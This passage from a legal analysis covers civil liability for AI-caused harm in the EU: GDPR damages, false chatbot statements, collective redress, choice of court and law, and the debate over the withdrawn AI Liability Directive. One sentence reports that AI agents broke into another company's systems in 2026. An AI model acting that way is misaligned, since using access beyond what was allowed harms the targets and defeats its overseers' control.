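The Bundesgerichtshof applied these principles in November 2024 (VI ZR 10/24). Strangers had used Facebook's contact search to match phone numbers with profiles, and data from about 533 million users later appeared online. The claimant sought at least €1,000, but the Cologne appeal court awarded him nothing. The Bundesgerichtshof held that losing control of one's data is damage even without fear or misuse. It sent the case back and suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for the loss of control alone. The amount depends on how sensitive the data are, who had access to them and for how long, and whether the person can regain control, for instance by changing a phone number.

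A job application reveals more than a phone number, so the accountant might get somewhat more than €100. In January 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof left in place a €500 award to a woman whose phone company had wrongly reported a disputed debt to SCHUFA, which could have damaged her credit. If the data theft leads to financial loss, for example through fraud, Article 82 covers that too, but the victim must show that the fraudster used data from this leak.

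An unlawful automated decision can also lead to a claim under Article 82. If the employer let the software reject the accountant without a valid exception under Article 22, she could claim compensation for her distress. Recovering lost wages would be much harder, because the employer could argue that a human recruiter would have rejected her too.

### False statements

In Germany, a false claim about a conviction violates the general personality right, which courts protect as an "other right" under §823(1) of the Civil Code. Companies have a narrower version of this right. The victim can seek an order to stop the statement, or compensation. The order is much easier to get because it does not require fault.

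German courts have ordered companies to stop making false automated statements. In February 2024 the Kiel Regional Court ruled against the operator of a business information portal whose software had matched a commercial register notice with the wrong company. The portal reported that this company faced deletion from the register because it had no assets. The operator blamed the software, but the court held the operator directly responsible because it had chosen to publish automatically generated information. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Grok's account on X had falsely claimed that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact, and the court treated this as xAI's own statement.

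Neither case produced damages for a loss of reputation. A company that disobeys such an order risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but the money goes to the state, whereas French courts can impose a penalty payment that goes to the claimant. The Hamburg case concerned public posts from an account that xAI ran. A chatbot's answer to one employer is harder to prove because the same question may produce a different answer the next day. The accountant may also never learn why her application failed.

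German courts award money for non-material harm to the personality right only if the violation is serious and nothing else, such as a retraction, would make up for it. They award money more readily when the victim's identity has a market price. In August 2025 a Berlin court awarded a voice actor €4,000, based on the fee he could have charged, after a YouTuber used an AI imitation of his voice in two videos. This is little help to an accountant, who cannot normally charge for the use of her name.

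She has two better options:

- §824 of the Civil Code covers false factual statements that endanger someone's credit or career. It compensates pure economic loss, and carelessness is enough. If the second employer testifies that it rejected her because of the chatbot, she could claim the lost wages from the chatbot's provider.
- The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and its Article 82 has no threshold of seriousness. She might therefore get a few hundred euros for a false statement that would be too minor for compensation under the personality right. It is unsettled how the accuracy requirement applies to a chatbot that generates text from probabilities, and companies cannot use this route at all.

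French law generally compensates financial loss more readily, but false statements are an exception. The Press Act of 1881 governs defamation, which means attributing a specific fact to someone that harms their honour or reputation. Since 2000 the Cour de cassation has refused to let victims avoid that Act by suing under the general fault rule in Article 1240. They must meet its strict formal requirements and sue within three months of publication. For chatbots, it is unclear when publication happens and whether each new answer starts a new period. A business can still rely on Article 1240 if the statement disparages its products or services rather than the business itself. French judges can also order a website or chatbot operator to remove unlawful content, which will often be quicker than a claim for damages.

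### Suing together

Many of these claims are too small to bring alone. If the accountant sues for €100 in Germany and loses, court fees and both sides' lawyers would cost her roughly €470 at the statutory rates. Her lawyer would earn about €150, which would hardly cover the time needed to read the hacked company's security reports. Nobody would commission a €50,000 expert report for a single claim of this size. But if the theft affected 10,000 people, their claims would total €1 million, and the report would cost each of them €5.

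Directive (EU) 2020/1828 requires every member state to allow representative actions. Organisations that the state has approved, usually consumer associations, can sue a business for breaking any of the EU laws listed in an annex, which include the GDPR, the AI Act and the product liability rules. An organisation can ask for an order to stop the practice without proving fault or individual loss, and the affected people do not have to sign up. It can also ask for redress, including compensation, if EU or national law already gives the affected people that right, as the directive does not create new rights to damages. States can choose whether people have to join a redress action or are included unless they opt out, but people living in another member state always have to join.

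In Germany people must register their claims to join a collective action, and can do so until three weeks after the hearing ends. The claims must be essentially similar, so claims for the flat €100 for loss of control are easier to bundle than claims for distress, which varies from person to person. An outside funder may take no more than 10 per cent of the proceeds, or €100,000 in this example, which may not attract many funders to a case that could take years and fail. In December 2024, after the Facebook scraping, the consumer federation vzbv asked a Hamburg court only to establish Meta's liability, so users would still have to claim the money afterwards.

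The directive protects only consumers, and its annex does not list the equality directives. German job applicants therefore cannot use it against a discriminatory scoring system, and each has to sue separately within the AGG's deadlines. France's April 2025 reform of group actions went further than the directive. Approved associations can now sue a business over any breach of a legal duty and for any kind of damage, and trade unions can bring cases about discrimination at work. If the accountant and 500 other women had applied in Lyon, a single group action could cover all of them.

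## Which country's law applies and how far national rules diverge

A company that sells across the EU may face 27 sets of liability rules, but an injured person usually has to deal with only one or two. The Brussels I Regulation determines which country's courts can hear a claim, and the Rome II Regulation determines which country's law those courts apply.

A hypothetical Dutch contractor uses autonomous diggers on building sites in Strasbourg, France, and across the Rhine in Kehl, Germany. It installs a faulty software update without testing it, and the next morning a digger at each site cuts a power cable. At each site, a nearby bakery has to close for the day and loses €2,000 in sales.

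### Choosing a court

Both bakeries can sue in the Netherlands, because Article 4 of Brussels I lets claimants sue a defendant in its home country. Article 7(2) also lets them sue where the harmful event occurred. In *Bier* (1976), the EU Court of Justice let the claimant choose between the place of the damage and the place of the act that caused it. The Kehl bakery can therefore also sue in Kehl and the Strasbourg bakery in Strasbourg.

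If several EU companies may be responsible, a claimant can sue them together in the home country of any one of them, provided the claims are closely connected. This is useful when one company developed the AI system and another used it.

Brussels I mostly leaves jurisdiction over companies based outside the EU to national rules. German and French courts accept claims over harm that occurred on their territory, and Article 14 of the French Civil Code even lets French nationals sue a foreign company in France over harm they suffered elsewhere. Collecting the money may be harder than winning the case, since a German judgment against a company whose assets are all in California needs recognition there. Many large AI companies serve Europeans through Irish subsidiaries, which avoids this problem if the subsidiary is the right defendant.

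It is hard to say where a purely financial loss occurred. In *Universal Music* (2016), the EU Court held that the location of the claimant's bank account is not enough by itself to give a court jurisdiction. Someone who lost savings by buying shares because of an AI system's false report about a company would need another link to the court, perhaps the place where they bought the shares.

### Choosing the law

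Under Article 4 of Rome II, the law of the country where the damage occurs governs the claim, regardless of where the defendant acted. This holds in every member state except Denmark, which does not take part in Rome II. A Dutch court would therefore apply German law to the Kehl bakery and French law to the Strasbourg one, a few kilometres away. The same update cost each bakery €2,000 in sales, which is pure economic loss, like the lentil processor's lost profit. For ordinary carelessness, the Kehl bakery would get nothing, while the Strasbourg one could recover its €2,000.

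There are exceptions. If the digger in Kehl had injured a Dutch tourist, Dutch law would normally govern her claim against the contractor, because both are based in the Netherlands. A court can also apply another country's law if the case is manifestly more closely connected with it, for example through an existing contract between the parties.

Claims against manufacturers fall under a separate rule, Article 5 of Rome II, which first applies the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was on sale there. But France, Spain, the Netherlands and four other member states instead apply a 1973 Hague convention that combines the same factors differently, so two courts could apply different laws to the same defective product. The difference matters less where the revised Product Liability Directive has made national rules similar.

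The choice of court still affects the evidence a claimant can get. Under Article 22 of Rome II, the law that governs the claim determines legal presumptions and the burden of proof, but the court follows its own country's rules for obtaining documents. A person injured in Kehl who doubts that a German court would order disclosure of the digger's logs could sue in the Netherlands, where a 2025 reform strengthened the right to inspect data that the other side holds. The Dutch court would still decide the claim under German tort law. The AI Liability Directive's minimum rules would have reduced the need to choose a court for its evidence rules.

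If the update had cut cables in ten countries, the Dutch courts could hear all the claims but would have to apply all ten countries' laws. The Strasbourg court could hear claims only for damage there, unless the contractor had also acted in Strasbourg. The parties can agree on a single law after the event, but the contractor has little reason to accept one that compensates everybody.

### Privacy and personality rights

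Rome II does not cover violations of privacy and personality rights, including defamation. Governments could not agree on a rule, partly because publishers feared foreign libel laws, so each country applies its own. In Germany, Article 40 of the Introductory Act to the Civil Code applies the law of the country where the defendant acted, unless the victim chooses the law of the country where the harm occurred. An accountant in Leipzig whom a chatbot accused of embezzlement could therefore choose German law against a provider in Ireland, as long as she did so early in the proceedings. French courts consider both the place of the act and the place of the harm. Because national rules differ, the choice of court can change which law applies to these claims.

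She could sue the Irish provider in Germany. In *eDate* (2011), the EU Court held that the victim of an online publication can sue in the country where they have their centre of interests, usually where they live, and claim there for all the harm, wherever it occurred. In other countries where people could read the statement, a victim can claim only for the harm in that country, and since 2017 cannot obtain an order to remove or correct the statement. The Court developed these rules for websites that anyone can visit. A chatbot's answer to a single employer may count as causing harm only where the employer read it, which in her case is also Germany.

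Data protection claims are simpler, because Article 79 of the GDPR lets people sue where they live and the main rules are the same across the EU. National law still determines how courts calculate compensation, and lawyers disagree about whether Rome II's privacy exception applies.

### Bertolini's case for strict liability

The example of the two bakeries shows that national laws can treat the same loss differently. It is less clear whether these differences will get worse, or whether the AI Liability Directive would have prevented them.

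Bertolini (2025) gives the most detailed argument that national rules will diverge further, in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. He notes that national courts already understand fault and causation differently. Even EU directives have not removed such differences, since Germany and France applied the 1985 product liability rules in quite different ways. He also expects some states to favour victims and others innovators, and governments to be reluctant to give up their own statutes and case law once these are in place.

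Bertolini also thinks that liability rules could influence product design. If manufacturers always had to pay for accidents with driverless cars, they might remove the steering wheel, whereas a rule that made owners pay might lead to a different design. Companies could then sell different products in different member states. He bases this prediction on economic theory rather than observation.

He compares four policy options, which he ranks as follows, from best to worst:

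- Introduce strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with no cap on damages and hardly any defences. Whoever paid the victim could then recover the money from others in the supply chain.
- Introduce an EU rule of fault-based liability for high-risk systems, with fault defined through specific duties of providers and deployers.
- Withdraw the proposal.
- Adopt the proposal unchanged.

Although Bertolini is very worried about divergence, he considers adopting the directive worse than not adopting it, because he thinks a weak directive would have blocked a better law later. He expects national rules to diverge in both cases. He thinks the proposal's presumptions would have fitted badly with national ideas of fault and causation, and that judges would have preferred the strict liability rules they already knew.

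That is a guess about politics, and the proposal itself gives a reason to doubt it. Article 5 would have required the Commission to carry out a review after five years and consider strict liability as part of it. The withdrawal created no such obligation, and no better proposal has followed so far.

He wants victims to have one obvious defendant, but his preferred model makes both the provider and the deployer liable. This could still help victims a great deal, because they would not have to show which of the two caused the accident.

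### The cost to small companies

Nannini is concerned about European companies. A start-up that wants to sell an AI system in ten countries needs legal advice on ten liability regimes, while a large American company already has lawyers for this and can spread their cost over more customers. He concludes that withdrawing the directive, which the Commission presented as simplification, mostly helps large foreign companies.

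Fixed legal costs plausibly weigh more on small companies, but Nannini has no measurements of AI liability costs. One of his main figures is that the GDPR reduced company profits by 8.1 per cent on average and by 8.5 per cent for small firms. The GDPR is a single EU regulation, so this mostly shows that harmonised rules can be expensive too. He also suggests that foreign companies can choose to enter the EU through a country with favourable liability rules. For ordinary tort claims, Rome II makes that choice largely pointless, because it applies the law of the country where the damage occurs. A company in Dublin that injures someone in Lyon faces French law, just as a company in Paris would.

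The Commission's 2022 proposal cited an economic study predicting that harmonised AI liability rules would raise the value of relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7 per cent and add between €500 million and €1.1 billion in market value. It also cited a 2020 survey in which 43 per cent of companies that planned to use AI but had not started named liability as an external obstacle. The survey is evidence that companies were worried about liability, but not that the directive would have reassured them. The trade and market figures are forecasts that nobody can test, because the proposal was withdrawn.

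### The governments' doubts

Several governments did not believe there was a problem to solve. According to press reports that Nannini cites, France told the Council in October 2024 that the proposal "does not seem justified" and might do more harm than good. Czechia pointed out that no court cases showed a need for new legislation. Belgium and Austria feared that the proposal's complexity would reduce legal certainty, and even supporters of its aims, such as Sweden and the Netherlands, found it too complicated. A working group of Germany's state justice ministries also considered existing law adequate.

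Czechia's argument rests on observed evidence, which the other side mostly lacks. But there may be few cases either because AI systems have rarely injured people in ways that existing law cannot handle, or because people do not sue when they cannot get the evidence they need, a problem the proposal was meant to address. Researchers could not tell which by counting judgments. They would also have to examine complaints, insurance claims and cases that lawyers turned down.

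The French view is also easier to hold in France, where claimants can already get evidence orders before trial and rely on strict liability for damage caused by things. Disclosure was the most contested part of the proposal. Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania said they had no comparable procedure for obtaining evidence so early, which made the change harder for them to accept but also meant their claimants had more to gain from it.

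Frattone, writing on Verfassungsblog, objected to the fragmentation argument for a different reason. The proposal dealt only with procedure, so companies would still have needed a tort lawyer in each country. She concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses. The example of the bakeries supports her argument. The directive might have made it easier for the bakery in Kehl to prove that the contractor's carelessness caused the digger to cut the cable, but the bakery still could not have recovered its lost sales under German law.

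### What states have done so far

The Commission reported in 2022 that the national AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal mentioned plans to clarify liability. Italy has since gone further with Law 132 of 2025, which directed the government to write rules protecting people harmed by AI, including rules on the burden of proof that take account of the AI Act's risk categories. This is close to what the withdrawn directive was meant to do for the whole EU.

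On 10 June 2026 the Italian cabinet gave preliminary approval to two decrees that cover civil and criminal liability, among other subjects (Briotti 2026, *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale*). The draft lets victims claim directly from the defendant's insurer but does not require companies to have insurance, so the rule would not help victims of uninsured companies (NT+ Diritto, *Danni da intelligenza artificiale*). It is unclear whether the liability rules have taken effect.

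Germany legislated earlier, but only for cars. A 2021 law allows driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas. The vehicle's keeper is liable without fault, as for an ordinary car, but the usual caps are doubled to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. France's 1985 law on traffic accidents has no such caps. This difference is much older than driverless cars. Germany mostly extended its existing system to a new kind of vehicle, although Bertolini treats the 2021 law as a sign of fragmentation.

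Belgium replaced its general tort rules on 1 January 2025, with a new Book 6 of its Civil Code. Several of the changes matter for AI:

- The keeper of a tangible thing is liable without fault if a defect in it causes damage. A robot with faulty software probably qualifies, but software alone does not. French law requires no defect.
- A customer can generally sue a contractual partner, or that partner's subcontractor, in tort, unless the law or a contract excludes this. French law usually makes the customer sue the partner under the contract.
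- If similar acts by several people could each have caused the damage and nobody can tell which one did, each pays in proportion to the probability that they caused it. It is uncertain whether a programmer's error and a user's error would count as similar.

Since 2020, Belgian judges have been able to reverse the burden of proof in exceptional cases where the normal rule would be manifestly unreasonable. This power goes further than the presumption in the withdrawn directive, although judges may rarely use it.

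These laws show that states are willing to adopt their own rules, as Bertolini expected. But Belgium was modernising its whole law of torts and Germany was regulating road traffic, so only the Italian decree looks like a response to the kind of problem the directive addressed. That decree follows from a law Italy was already drafting before the withdrawal. The differences that matter most to a claimant today, such as the German treatment of pure economic loss, are decades old.

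### The dispute of autumn 2026

Calls for new EU rules began soon after the Commission announced the withdrawal. In April 2025 the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei and the conservative Axel Voss, who had led Parliament's work on the proposal, warned in a letter that the withdrawal could fragment the law and weaken protection for victims (summarised in MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* (2025)). According to Nannini, they also recalled that negotiators had dropped safeguards from the AI Act on the understanding that the liability directive would cover them.

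The dispute returned to Parliament's plenary on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

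Van Sparrentak's demand about testing responds to a gap in the revised Product Liability Directive. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A European company in that position would have to rely on national law, because the directive protects only natural persons and generally does not apply to a system that its developer has not yet released.

Kokalari's answer does not address this. Fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating anyone, as Benifei argued in an interview cited in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). The centre-right was itself divided. Voss proposed an international inspection system for AI, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, that would include liability requirements.

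Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal on behalf of the Commission. He said the Commission had supported the directive but met "big reluctance by the Council", and that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. A week earlier, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

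The Commission has not announced a new liability proposal since the debate. Its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a plan for AI in five industrial sectors and support for chips, data and computing power, but the passages on AI do not mention liability. On 10 November Renew Europe, the liberal group in Parliament, held a seminar on chatbots that harm children. The group's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) refers to the Commission's promise to assess whether a new proposal is warranted, and suggests that the Commission examine how easily families can obtain redress.

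The Council would also have to approve any new proposal. The strict liability that Bertolini recommends would change far more national law than the directive that France considered unjustified, so governments would probably resist it at least as strongly. Frattone suggests rules for particular sectors or uses as a more feasible alternative. These would be easier to fit into existing national law, but compensation for harm from other AI systems would still depend on the law of the country where the damage occurred.
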